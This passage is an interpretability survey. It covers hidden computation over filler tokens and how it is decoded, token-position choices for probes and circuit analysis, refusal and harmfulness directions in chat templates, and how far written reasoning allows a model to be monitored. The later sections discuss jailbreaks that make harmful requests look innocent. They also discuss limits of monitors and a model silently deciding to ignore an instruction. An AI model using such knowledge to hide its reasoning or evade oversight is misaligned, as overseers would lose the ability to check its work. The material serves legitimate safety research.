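The attention measurements come from a simpler task, in which the model adds a given number to one fact. With or without filler, 70% to 90% of the attention from the answer position goes to the instructions and the solved examples. In DeepSeek V3 without filler, the share going to the question peaks at 15.8%, at layer 40. With filler, that share is only 3% to 4% at the same layer, while the filler receives 13% with ten dots and 18% with 100. In the middle layers, 5% to 12% of the attention from the filler positions goes to the question, and later filler positions also attend to earlier ones.

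Brauer and colleagues describe this as a relay from question to filler to answer, which replaces the direct route. The attention weights are consistent with a relay but don't establish one, because a hundred dots next to the answer might attract attention even if they held no information, as attention sinks do. The 3% to 4% figures may also understate the importance of the direct route, because they combine all the heads in a layer, and a few of those heads could still attend mostly to the question.

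### Where 74, 6 and 80 appear

To find out what the positions hold, the researchers applied the logit lens at every layer of every filler position. They ranked only the number tokens and counted how often the top one was exactly right. DeepSeek V3 answered 244 of 1,000 two-fact questions correctly with ten dots, and in these the three numbers were most readable at different places:

| Number | Most readable at | Layer | Share of correct answers |
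|---|---|---|---|
| First fact (74) | the label "Filler:" | 50 | 78.7% |
| Second fact (6) | one of the dots | 51 | 57.8% |
| Sum (80) | the answer position | 59 | 88.5% |

The first fact is therefore strongest at the label just before the dots, but the label is as blank as a dot because it is the same in every prompt. The facts appear in the same general order in Kimi K2, and in DeepSeek V3 when the filler is counting or 50 dots. Without filler, the two facts are only weakly readable and don't appear at separate positions.

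The reading of the sum is the least informative of the three because layer 59 is one layer below the top, where a model about to output 80 will almost inevitably show 80. If the model does most of the adding at this position, the arrangement resembles the minimal arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B, where the other positions only supply numbers. But the sum sometimes shows up earlier too. When the researchers pooled the readings over the filler, the sum was among the ten highest-ranked numbers in 54% of correct answers.

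The table shows the layers where the lens reads each number best, but the model may have computed the number many layers earlier. If heads at layer 40 of the answer position fetch the facts, then under the reading rule the facts must already be in the filler columns by that layer, in a form that the lens reads less well.

When the model answers incorrectly, the two facts are usually still present and the sum is missing. Both facts were among the top two numbers in 55% of DeepSeek V3's 756 wrong answers, compared with 34% of its correct ones. The sum was among the top two in 2.0% of wrong answers and 21.7% of correct ones. Both facts probably appear in the top two more often in wrong answers because the sum takes one of those places less often. Kimi K2 shows the same contrast.

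Brauer and colleagues conclude that the model retrieves the facts but fails to combine them. Finding both facts is good evidence that retrieval worked. The missing sum is weaker evidence that the model failed to combine them, because a model that outputs 79 will show little trace of 80 near the end anyway. The error could also arise because the facts reach the answer position too weakly or too late, as happens in two-step recall. On questions about letters in the names of capitals, some errors seem to come from failed retrieval, since the city was readable in 48% of DeepSeek V3's wrong answers and 58% of its correct ones.

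### The same steps over many columns

The systems of equations allow a comparison with written reasoning. In the example from the previous section, the prompt sets bec to 50, and the steps are 100, 79 (the value of cad), 158 and 129. The readings are averages over 500 problems for each condition (no filler, 25 dots and written working).

Without filler, the values appear in the answer column, with early steps in lower layers and the answer near the top. With dots, they appear in the same order of depth but across the filler columns. With written working, each value appears just before the model writes it. The model therefore appears to use the dots to run its ordinary unwritten calculation over more columns, as the depth limit would lead us to expect, rather than to perform one of the written steps silently at each dot. Brauer and colleagues treat this as a visual comparison on one task,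 not as proof that the two algorithms differ.

The computation in two-fact addition looks more divided across positions, since the two facts are strongest at different ones. It is unclear whether the columns in the equations task also do different parts of the computation or mostly repeat each other.

### Transplanting the cache

The lens can't show whether later positions use any of this. To test that, the researchers transplanted parts of the KV cache, a form of activation patching:

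1. They choose two questions that share the given number but ask for different facts, such as silicon's atomic number plus 62 and carbon's atomic number plus 62. One is the donor and the other the target.
2. They run the model on both prompts and save the keys and values at every layer.
3. They replace the target's keys and values at the filler positions with the donor's. The target's question stays in place.
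4. They let the model produce its answer and check how it ranks the donor's answer among all possible next tokens.

With silicon as the donor and carbon as the target, the model should answer 68. The test is whether 76 rises in the ranking. The dots are the same in both prompts, so only information about the question can make 76 more likely.

| Task for DeepSeek V3 | Pairs | Rank of donor's answer before | Rank after | Model outputs donor's answer |
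|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a given number, 100 dots | 500 | 96 | 11 | 13% |
| System of equations, 100 dots | 409 | 236 | 15 | 6.4% |
| Two facts, only the first differs, 50 dots | 405 | 88 | 18 | 7.4% |
| Two facts, only the second differs, 50 dots | 436 | 90 | 32 | 2.8% |

These shifts show that the filler is not only an attention sink, since a sink's contents would be nearly the same for both questions. The filler positions hold information about the particular question, and the answer depends on it.

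However, the transplant seldom determines the answer. On the one-fact task, the model output the donor's answer in 13% of cases, and in 22% of those where it had answered the donor's question correctly and the target's incorrectly. On the equations, the transplant changed the answer in 34.7% of cases but produced the donor's answer in only 6.4%, so about four fifths of the changes led to some other wrong or unrelated number. The change in rank is also smaller than it sounds. In a vocabulary of about 129,000 tokens, a number at rank 96 is already one of the likelier continuations, and a number at rank 11 is still not the output.

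One likely reason is that the answer position can still attend to the target's question. It then gets information about silicon from the filler and about carbon from the question, and the answer may match neither. The filler seems to be an important source of information for the answer, but not the only one.

The two-fact pairs also test whether the positions identified by the lens affect the answer. With 50 dots, the filler region has 53 positions. At 12 of them, the first fact was the lens's top number in more than 15% of correct answers. Transplanting these 12 raised the donor's answer by 65 places, or 93% of the 70 places gained by transplanting all 53. Transplanting the other 41 raised it by 12 places and never made the model output the donor's answer. For the second fact, transplanting 16 positions recovered 85% of the shift.

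This is the best evidence that the readings reflect something the model uses. But the localisation is looser than the 93% figure implies, since the 12 positions produced the donor's answer in 4.4% of cases, against 7.4% for the whole region. Stricter thresholds selected fewer positions and recovered less, and the researchers concluded that each fact is spread over several positions.

### Computed at the dots, or copied there

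A transplant shows that the filler holds information the model uses, but not where the model computed it. In the recall experiments, models usually retrieved facts at the last token of the subject's name. DeepSeek V3 could likewise retrieve 74 at "tungsten", and the filler positions could then just copy the number and pass it on.

The equation results make it less likely that the columns only copy the prompt. If they did, they should hold the number the prompt supplies more often than the values computed from it. But the supplied number (50 in the example) is among the top five numbers over the filler in only 22% of correct answers. The computed value (79) is there in 95%, the next product (158) in 86%, and the final answer in 65%.

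The model could still have computed 79 before reaching the filler, because the value of cad doesn't depend on the question. But 158 and 129 do depend on it, so the model can compute them only in the last few columns of the question or later. Their frequent appearance over the filler is better evidence of computation there than the retrieved facts are. It isn't conclusive, because the model could have computed them in the last columns of the question, and the transplants tested only the value of cad.

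### Decoding without knowing the answer

To find 74 at a filler position, the researchers had to know that they were looking for 74. They therefore built a pipeline that recovers the hidden values without labels or training:

1. Record the residual stream at every layer and every filler position.
2. Apply the logit lens to the upper half of the layers. For each token, subtract its average probability at the same layer and position over the other questions in the set, which removes tokens that appear whatever the question is.
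3. Add up the resulting scores over all layers and positions, and keep the 50 highest-ranked tokens.
4. Give this list to another language model, the judge, and ask which numbers or concepts the first model was working with.

The score of token w for question e is therefore

score(w, e) = the sum over layers l and filler positions i of [ Pₑ(w | l, i) − the mean over all questions of P(w | l, i) ]

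where Pₑ(w | l, i) is the probability that the logit lens gives to w at layer l and position i. One list begins with the Chinese word for boron, "Neptune", "filler" and "93", and also contains "5", "Np" and "uranium". Boron has atomic number 5 and neptunium, whose symbol is Np, has 93, so a judge can infer that the numbers were 5 and 93.

The judges were Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and they saw neither the question nor the output. The table gives the share of correctly answered questions for which the hidden value was among the top two tokens of the relevant type, or among the judge's top two guesses. For two-fact addition, both facts had to be among the top two.

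| Task | Model | No judge | Haiku | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a given number | DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 89.3% | 94.3% |
| Two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 51.1% | 82.3% |
| Two facts | Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 75.7% | 90.0% |
| Letter in a name | DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 85.9% | 92.7% |
| Letter in a name | Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 83.9% | 90.2% |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% | 82.6% |

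So recovery is 82% to 94% with the better judge and 35% to 85% without a judge. Most misses are near misses. When DeepSeek V3's top two numbers lacked one of the two facts, the first fact was still in the list in 92.5% of cases and the second in 77.0%. In the equations, when the value of cad wasn't ranked first, the next product ranked first 67% of the time.

Subtracting the average doesn't always help. With ten dots as filler, it raised Sonnet's recovery of both facts from 73.8% to 82.4%, but when the filler is counting, it can suppress the numbers the judge needs, because they are also in the filler.

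### What the judge contributes

The judge relies on the particular list rather than guessing from the kind of task alone. When Brauer and colleagues gave it the list from a different question of the same type, recovery fell to between 0% and about 3%.

Two further controls, both on two-fact addition with Sonnet, examined how it uses the list:

| What the judge received | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
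| Full list | 82.3% | 90.0% |
| Only the numbers in the list | 36.4% | 73.1% |
| Full list, with the two right numbers replaced by random ones | 39.2% | 28.2% |
| No judge, top two numbers | 35.2% | 74.1% |

Given only numbers, the judge did no better than taking the top two. It needs words such as "boron" to identify which numbers belong together. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the judge selects numbers from the list instead of generating them.

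That is only partly right. After the researchers removed the right numbers and put in random replacements that could mislead Sonnet, it still named both right numbers in 39.2% of DeepSeek V3's cases, presumably by recalling the atomic numbers of the elements in the list. The question names those elements, and the filler positions attend to the question, so "boron" in the list may be a trace of the prompt rather than of retrieval. Some of the 82.3% therefore reflects chemical facts that the judge supplied. Questions about capitals could have the same problem, since a judge could infer Chandigarh from a trace of "Haryana", but the researchers didn't run these two controls on them.

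The equations give the clearest figure because their variable names are nonsense and their numbers are random, which leaves the judge nothing to infer from. The pipeline alone recovers 82.1%, and the judge adds almost nothing to that.

In all these tests, the judge's instructions also give it some help. For the sums, they mention a calculation and specify one number or two, depending on the task. Someone examining an unfamiliar model often wouldn't know that much.

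### Animal names and Fibonacci numbers

Baherwani and colleagues studied filler in Qwen3-235B and got less clear results. Their experiments on token order, patching and probing used a task in which the model counts how many different variables a short piece of code assigns. Filler made of animal names improves the model's accuracy on this task a good deal, while Fibonacci numbers improve it only a little. The experiments compare these two kinds of filler at a length of 100 tokens.

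The order of the filler tokens matters. Fifty animal tokens followed by 50 Fibonacci tokens gave most of the benefit of animal names alone, but the reverse order did worse than Fibonacci numbers alone. The causal mask may explain the asymmetry, since it lets earlier filler tokens influence later columns but not vice versa.

The researchers then copied the residual stream over the whole filler from a run with animal names into a run with Fibonacci numbers, at one layer after another. They measured

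recovery = (patched accuracy − Fibonacci accuracy) / (animal accuracy − Fibonacci accuracy)

| Patched layer (of 94) | Recovery |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 1.11 |
| 30 | 1.14 |
| 40 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 60 | 0.40 |
| 70 | −0.13 |
| 80 | −0.07 |
| 90 | −0.06 |

Patching any of the measured layers up to 30 recovered over 90% of the difference, and Baherwani and colleagues conclude that the benefit arises in early layers. But the result at layer 0 doesn't support this. The layer-0 vectors contain little more than each token's identity, and the model recomputes every later layer from them. Patching them all is almost the same as replacing the Fibonacci numbers with animal names, so recovery should be close to 100% wherever the useful computation happens.

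The higher layers are more informative. Patching at layer 30 still recovers the whole difference, so nothing essential can have moved from the filler to later positions before then. Patching at layer 70 recovers nothing, so the necessary information has already moved by that point. The useful transfer seems to happen mostly between these layers. The small negative values may be noise, although the researchers think they show that late activations from animal names do harm in the other run.

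Patching a single position recovered nothing meaningful. This agrees with DeepSeek V3, where each fact was spread over a dozen or more positions.

This patch changes the kind of filler but keeps the question the same, unlike the cache transplants. It could transfer partial results about the code, or some fixed property of animal names that puts the model into a better state for counting. Baherwani and colleagues also note that early activations may steer later computation without containing any of its results.

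Their probes offer some evidence of partial results. They averaged the vectors over the whole filler and trained a probe to predict the right answer, with chance at 20%. At layer 75, the probe was right 70.0% of the time with animal names, 54.7% with Fibonacci numbers and 56.0% without filler. Accuracy was 9 to 21 points higher with animal names than without filler at every layer tested from 15 upwards. Accuracy without filler changed by as much as 15 points from one tested layer to the next, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain. The probe may also do part of the counting itself.

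### Filler that has no access to the question

The strongest evidence against a single explanation comes from attention knockout on four-digit multiplication. Without solved examples, Qwen3-235B got 57.3% of the products right with no filler and 60.9% with counting as filler. Blocking the filler positions from attending to anything before them, including the question, left accuracy at 60.7%, so almost all of the gain remained.

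Under this block, the filler columns are the same for every question, so they can't hold a partial product or relay information from the question to the answer. Any contribution from the filler must come from its effect on the answer position, for example by changing how attention is distributed there or by moving the answer further from the question.

The same thing happened when the filler was random numbers and the prompt included ten solved examples. Accuracy was 64.3% without filler, 66.4% with it, and 68.4% when the filler was blocked from attending to anything before it.

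These effects are small. Each score comes from 1,000 problems and has a standard error of about 1.5 points. In the more detailed experiments, the score for unblocked counting filler varied from 47.2% to 50.8% across comparisons that should have been identical. The same set-up also scored about 10 points lower in those experiments than in the main one, which the paper doesn't explain. Differences of 1 to 3 points between blocked routes are therefore weak evidence about which route matters. But the block never clearly removed the gain, which it should have done if the gain depended on the question reaching the filler.

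### Explanations that remain

The two sets of results are compatible because they come from different models and tasks. DeepSeek V3 gains up to 30 points on problems with a few easy steps, each with a result that fits in one token. Qwen3-235B gains a few points on multiplication, where the useful intermediate results are less obvious. Neither group ran the other's decisive test. Blocking DeepSeek V3's filler from the question would show how much of its gain depends on the relay, and cache transplants between multiplication problems would show whether Qwen's filler contains any information about those problems.

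At least three explanations remain possible, and more than one could apply to the same model:

- The filler columns compute parts of the answer, and the answer position reads them. The products in the equations task are the best evidence.
- The filler columns copy results from the question and make them easier for the answer position to find. The transplants are compatible with this too.
- The filler changes the state of the answer position without holding anything about the question. The masking results on multiplication require something of this kind.

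*Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) develops a version of the third explanation. It attributes the benefit of long strings of repeated punctuation to how they change the first layer's attention outputs at the meaningful tokens and leave fewer MLP activations near zero. Changing the activations directly, with no extra tokens, gave similar improvements. But under the causal mask, filler after the question could change activations only at the last few positions. The theory also doesn't explain why filler before the question, where it could affect every word, gives DeepSeek V3 and Claude Opus 4.5 little or no benefit.

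The transplants show that the contents of the filler influence the answer, but not that these contents produce the gain in accuracy. *The Temporal Residual* (2026) tests this in a model modified to carry an internal state forward from one position to the next, and trained to use filler. Filler raised the model's accuracy by 10 points, and setting the carried state to zero at the filler positions removed the gain. For an unmodified model, a fairer test would replace the filler's keys and values with their averages over many questions. This would preserve the distance, the attention and the type of token, removing only the information specific to the question. Neither Brauer and colleagues nor Baherwani and colleagues report such a test.

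### What the readout misses

The logit lens applies the output matrix to vectors that may not yet be in the format the matrix expects, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. This makes it unreliable in the lower layers, which is why the pipeline skips them. A newer method, the Jacobian lens, corrects for the change of format. At each layer, it first multiplies the vector h by a matrix J, which represents the average effect of a small change at that layer on the final layer:

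logit lens: softmax( W · norm(h) )

Jacobian lens: softmax( W · norm(J h) )

Here W is the output matrix and norm is the model's final rescaling step. Brauer and colleagues fitted this lens to DeepSeek V3. All three numbers in two-fact addition were most readable at the same layers and positions as before, and the accuracies were within about 2 points of the earlier ones.

Both lenses can describe activations only with tokens from the vocabulary. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which introduced the Jacobian lens, reports that in Claude models, the part of an activation that a few such tokens can describe never accounted for more than 10% of its variance. The lens could still capture more than 10% of the reasoning. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to evaluate 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens showed "nine" and then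 "seven" over a word of that sentence. Swapping the describable part of a concept also changed what the model reported far more often than swapping the rest.

But models use information that the lens doesn't show. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. It chose a suitable one, but "adjective" was not among the lens's top tokens. For the same passage, "adjective" appeared among them only when the model was asked for the part of speech.

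Brauer and colleagues chose tasks whose hidden steps are a number, an element or a city. They acknowledge that their pipeline can't detect computation in the attention patterns or along directions unrelated to the vocabulary. A goal might still be recognisable from related words, but a probability distribution, or a step the model has no word for, would be harder to recover. They also didn't test models that choose their filler strategically or have learned to disguise what they compute over it. The method needs the full activations, so outside researchers can't check it on Claude, Gemini or GPT models.

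## Choosing positions when explaining or probing a model

Most interpretability tools describe the vector at one token position. An accurate description of that vector can still lead to a wrong explanation, because the model may have performed the relevant computation at another position or across several.

### Features that fire on a comma

A sparse autoencoder takes the residual stream x at one position and rewrites it as a sum of learned directions:

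x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, dₖ is the direction of feature k, and fₖ is its activation, which is zero for nearly all features at any one position. To label a feature, researchers usually collect the texts where its activation is highest, mark the token where it fires, and ask a language model what the examples have in common.

The autoencoder receives only one position's vector, but attention has already added information to it from earlier positions. In the stories about John and Mark, the vector at the comma after "John hates parties" held John's preference, so a feature for dislike could fire on that comma. If someone labels the feature using only the marked token and its nearest neighbours, the label will be something like "commas after plural nouns". That label may predict quite well where the feature fires, but anyone searching for features related to dislike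 will miss the feature.

Giving the labelling model more of the context can cause the opposite mistake. The massive activations at the first period in LLaMA2-7B hardly depend on the text, so a feature that captures them represents the period's role as an attention sink. A labelling model that reads the whole preceding sentence may still label the feature with a theme that happens to appear in the top examples.

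Changing the clause and the punctuation separately can show which of them a feature on a punctuation token depends on. Suppose a feature's activation is 6 on the comma after "John hates parties", 0 on the comma after "John loves parties", and 5.5 when a period replaces the comma in the first case. The feature then depends on the clause and hardly on the comma.

Some feature labels also list the tokens whose scores the feature's direction raises. These lists work poorly for features that mainly affect later positions, such as the punctuation feature that Rofin and colleagues found in Gemma 2. Removing such a feature at one position and checking which later predictions change is more informative.

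Even when a feature is labeled correctly, finding it at a position isn't evidence that the model uses it there. Rofin and colleagues trained small models on random tokens followed by repetitions of whichever token had been most frequent. Knowing the most frequent token so far doesn't help predict the next random token, but probes could still read it in the random part. It was hardest to read when the researchers used separate parameters for the two parts and also blocked the gradient from later positions.

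### Attribution graphs and fixed attention

Anthropic's 2025 paper Circuit Tracing describes attribution graphs, which follow features from one position to another. The method replaces the model's MLPs with a substitute made of sparse features. Each feature node represents a feature at one position, and each edge measures how much one feature directly adds to another.

To compute the edges between positions, the method takes the attention weights αᵢⱼ from the original run and holds them fixed. Suppose a feature at position j has activation f and direction d, and a feature at position i responds to direction e. The effect that passes through one head is then

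effect = αᵢⱼ · f · ( e · W d )

where W is the head's value matrix followed by its output matrix. The graph shows what the head carried from j to i, but it takes for granted that the head read from j.

Fixing the attention weights can leave out the most interesting step. In GPT-2 small, the name movers complete "John gave a drink to" by copying "Mary", and the S-inhibition heads make them attend less to "John". A graph with fixed attention weights would show the copying but not this shift in attention. The detection of the second "John" could be almost absent from the graph, although the model's correct answer depends on it.

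Later in 2025, Anthropic researchers extended the approach to the attention scores. With the residual stream at each position written as a sum of features, a score becomes (apart from rescaling) a sum over pairs:

qᵢ · kⱼ = the sum over features a at i and b at j of fₐ f_b ( W_Q dₐ · W_K d_b ) + terms for what the features leave out

In the example, one pair might be an "avoid John" feature at "to" and a feature for the name at the first "John", and their product would be negative. But 100 active features at each position give 10,000 feature pairs for one head and one pair of positions. Softmax also depends only on the differences between positions' scores, so a feature pair that raises every position's score equally doesn't change where the head reads.

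### Circuits that average over positions

In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) measure attention by its effect on the answer. They change one query, key or value, recompute the head's output, and estimate how much the answer's score would change. Changing a query or key shows the effect of where the head attends, and changing a value shows the effect of the information it moves from that position.

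Their main target is a shortcut in automatic searches for circuits. These searches treat the model as a network of components and score each connection (or edge) between them. A common method estimates the effect of replacing component u's output with its output from an altered prompt:

score of the edge from u to v = ( zᵤ\* − zᵤ ) · ∇ᵥM

Here zᵤ and zᵤ\* are the outputs of u on the original and altered prompts, M is a measure such as the score difference between "Mary" and "John", and ∇ᵥM is its gradient at the input of v. The search then usually sums each edge's scores over all positions and keeps the highest-ranked edges.

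Adding an edge's scores across positions can hide its importance. An edge that scores +100 at one position and −95 at another has a total of 5, which ranks below an edge that scores 1 at each of ten positions. Even without negative scores, an edge that matters a lot at one position can rank below one that matters a little at every position.

Haklay and colleagues measured both problems in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. Preventing positive and negative scores from cancelling across positions changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges. Ranking edges by their largest score at any position instead of their total changed 17.5%. Repeating the same ranking on different subsets of the prompts changed only about 4%, so most of the difference comes from how the search treats positions.

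They then searched for circuits in which an edge can be present at one position and absent at another. On a task where GPT-2 small has to continue "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year, these circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than ordinary ones and matched the full model about as well. Part of that reduction is almost automatic, because an ordinary circuit must include each of its edges at every position. But the smaller circuit is a better explanation, since it specifies the positions where each component matters.

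Real prompts differ in length, so the fifth token may be a subject in one and a verb in another. Haklay and colleagues therefore divide prompts into spans with a common role, such as "subject" for both "war" and "Black Plague", and add up scores within each span. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet propose the spans, with or without information about which tokens most affected the studied model's answer. In the task with years, Claude put all four digits of the starting year in one span without this information, but separated the first two digits from the last two when it had the information, as human experts had done. The spans proposed with this information also gave more faithful circuits at small sizes.

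The best spans can also depend on the model. In Llama-3-8B, the automatic spans did slightly better on the Mary and John task than the spans researchers had designed for GPT-2 small. The method requires the same spans in the same order in every prompt, so it does not suit free-form text.

### Probing the answer, not the end of the answer

The choice of position can matter just as much for a simple probe. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to predict whether a model's answer to a question was correct. The models could respond at any length, as in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city…". Earlier work mostly probed the last token of the prompt or of the response. Orgad and colleagues also probed the tokens within the response that give the answer, here "Hartford", which they located with another language model.

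The table shows each probe's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The researchers chose the best layer separately for each position, using held-out data.

| Position of the probe | Mistral 7B, trivia | Mistral 7B, mathematics | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
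| Last token of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Second-to-last token of the response | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

On trivia, a probe predicts whether Mistral's answer is correct much better from the exact answer than from the end of the response or from before the model starts to answer. The end of the response gives the worst predictions of the three, so testing only before and after the answer could wrongly suggest that the answer's own positions add nothing. In Llama 3, the exact answer's advantage over the last token is large for mathematics but only 0.02 for trivia.

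Choosing the right tokens also helps without a probe. Using the lowest score of any output token as a measure of confidence gave an AUC of 0.63 for Mistral on trivia. Using only the tokens of the exact answer raised it to 0.75. Tokens outside the answer, such as those in "an iconic city", add noise.

The probes on exact answers may score higher partly because the vector there also represents which answer the model gave. If some answers are usually right, a probe could score well by recognising them. Testing on answers that never appeared in training would check for this. The probes also generalised poorly between tasks that need different skills, so even a probe at the best position isn't a general error detector.

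### Harmfulness and refusal in the chat template

Chat software surrounds each user message with a chat template, a set of fixed tokens that mark who is speaking. In Llama 3.1, five tokens separate the user's message from the reply: a marker that ends the user's turn, a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. Like filler, these tokens are the same for every request, but they come at the point where the model has to determine how to respond.

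In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the last token of the instruction with the last token of the template, two positions that both have access to the whole instruction. Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so the researchers looked at harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. Their vectors tended to group by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and by whether the model refused at the end of the template.

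A probe for "harmfulness" at the end of the template could therefore be detecting the coming refusal. It would then miss the harmful requests that the model is about to accept, which are the ones that matter most for safety. Zhao and colleagues also checked neighbouring positions and found the grouping by harmfulness only at the last instruction token. Removing the template tokens after the instruction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, which suggests that the refusal often forms at those tokens.

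To test the difference causally, they added a question asking whether the request could cause harm and had the model answer "Certainly" or "No". They took one direction from each position and added each to the model's activations on harmless requests. The harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal. The refusal direction could have pushed the model to say "No" even if the model judged the request harmful.

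In Qwen2, a detector based on the harmfulness measure correctly classified 75% of harmful requests that used persuasion to get around the model's refusals. Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text, correctly classified 17.8%. This shows that the earlier position can be useful in practice, though it doesn't compare two positions using the same method.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extracted the two directions again in newer models and reports the same separation in five model families. It took the harmfulness direction only from the end of the instruction and the refusal direction only from the template, so the result confirms that the directions differ, but not that each property is readable only at its own position. How much the directions differ also depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, they were most alike around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular at layer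 27.

In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) give further evidence for the template's role. In six models, they paired harmful requests with harmless ones of the same length. Many attention heads at the last position attended more to the template and less to the instruction when the request was harmful. Patching activations from the harmless run into the harmful one made the model more likely to comply when the patch covered the template than when it covered the instruction. The template patch should have some advantage, because their template region includes the position where the model predicts the first word of its reply.

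Template tokens can also be useful in the middle of a reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) took harmful and harmless replies, inserted the tokens that introduce the assistant's turn every 25 tokens, and probed the vectors there. These probes were over 99.5% accurate across several model families, clearly better than probes on the last token of the reply so far. Inserting a newline instead of the word "assistant" was much less effective, so an extra token position alone doesn't explain the result.

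The inserted column can use only what earlier columns contain, so the information was available in the reply even where a probe on the reply's last token did badly. But the new column might compute part of the harmfulness classification itself. Probing the inserted token is therefore a good way to detect harmful text, but success there is weaker evidence that the model had already classified the text as harmful in its normal run.

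### A worked choice of positions

Suppose a chat model with the Llama 3.1 template refuses "Write a letter that tricks a widow into sending money." but agrees to "Write a letter that thanks a widow for sending money." We want to know where it holds the information that leads to the refusal. If each word is one token, the two prompts line up position by position.

**Which positions to sweep.** The columns over "Write a letter that" are identical in both prompts because of the causal mask, so patching them must have no effect. This makes them a useful check on the code. The sweep should cover the seven positions from "tricks" to the period and the five template tokens. *COSMIC* (2025), a method for finding refusal directions, also searches the last five template positions at every layer. In a 32-layer model, our 12 positions give 384 position-layer combinations, and the best will look good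 partly by luck, so we should choose the combination on one set of prompts and report its accuracy on another.

Both prompts end in a period. If the harmful requests in a dataset mostly ended in periods and the harmless ones in question marks, a probe at the last instruction token could achieve high accuracy by detecting punctuation. *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo* (Maruyama, Pace and colleagues, 2026) shows how serious such problems can be. Its probes separated harmful from harmless requests very well even near the start of training, when the model had learned almost nothing. On pairs with the same sentence structure, where only the harmful content changed, the untrained model was close to chance. We should use pairs like these and run the same probe on an untrained copy of our model. The test set also needs harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses, or we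 can't tell whether the probe detects harmfulness or refusal.

**When to patch a span.** Patching the column over "tricks" alone may do nothing if the later words have already taken in its meaning. Patching single filler positions in Qwen3-235B also recovered nothing meaningful, so it makes sense to begin with whole spans and then narrow them down:

1. Copy the vectors over "thanks a widow for sending money." into the refused prompt, one layer at a time.
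2. Do the same with the first four template tokens. Patch the line break separately, because the model predicts its first word there.
3. Patch both spans together, in case either can make up for the loss of the other.
4. Divide any span that works into smaller parts.

As a control, we can copy the same span from another harmful request with the same structure. The model should still refuse. If it doesn't, the patch probably disrupts the model in some general way. Copying from the refused prompt into the accepted one tests whether the span is enough to cause a refusal.

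**A null result applies only to the position and layer patched.** Suppose that patching the period at layer 20 never changes the refusal in 100 such pairs. This patch then probably changes the refusal for less than about 3% of prompts of this kind. But the template columns may have read the period at layer 15, before the patch, which could be tested by patching the period at lower layers. They may also have read "tricks" directly, which could be tested by patching the period together with the other words.

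A probe that fails at the period shows even less, because the information may be at another position or in a form that a linear probe can't read. The information may also appear only later. Chua and colleagues studied attacks that rewrite a harmful request to look innocent. When these attacks succeeded, the harmfulness measure was low at the end of the instruction, but its peak within the reply was high.

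## Judging whether written reasoning is enough to oversee a model

Probing and patching need access to a model's activations, but many people who oversee models can see only what the model does and writes. In the usual arrangement, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), one AI model reviews another's actions and the text in which it plans them. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well such evidence lets us tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

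If a monitor finds nothing wrong in the text, the overseer still has to judge whether the model could have done the computation of concern without writing it down. If so, the monitor's result is only weak evidence that the computation didn't happen. Otherwise, the computation should have left a trace in the text, and the overseer has to judge whether the monitor would recognise it.

### Why long computations end up in the text

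The main argument for relying on written reasoning is that a model has to write down intermediate results when a task has more dependent steps than the depth limit allows. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument to recommend monitoring the chain of thought, but describes this method as imperfect and possibly fragile.

The depth limit guarantees only that the model uses the text, and oversight also requires that people can understand it. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) argue in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that pretraining makes this likely, because a model that has learned to predict human writing should use words with roughly their ordinary meanings. Later training on difficult problems rewards useful reasoning whether or not it is readable, so a lot of such training could weaken this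 tendency.

Emmons and colleagues tested the argument in 2025. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that Emmons's team chose tasks that models could do well only with written reasoning, and searched for prompts that would let the models succeed without a monitor noticing the behaviour in question. The models struggled to do this.

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses three types of test to measure how much a monitor can learn from written reasoning. In one, the researchers change some prompts, and the monitor has to tell from the reasoning which ones they changed. In another, the monitor has to identify the steps that led to a correct answer, and in the third, it has to predict a property of the response. OpenAI's summary of this work, *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, reports that monitors did far better with the chain of thought than with only actions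 and final outputs, and that longer reasoning was easier to monitor.

One objection is that the argument covers long computations, but a dangerous one may be short. A model may need only a step or two to decide to ignore an instruction. As models improve, they can also do longer tasks without writing out their reasoning. Developers have reasons to shorten the text too, since customers pay for each token and wait for it. *Monitoring Monitorability* lists length penalties among the reasons to expect monitorability to decline.

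### When the text and the computation come apart

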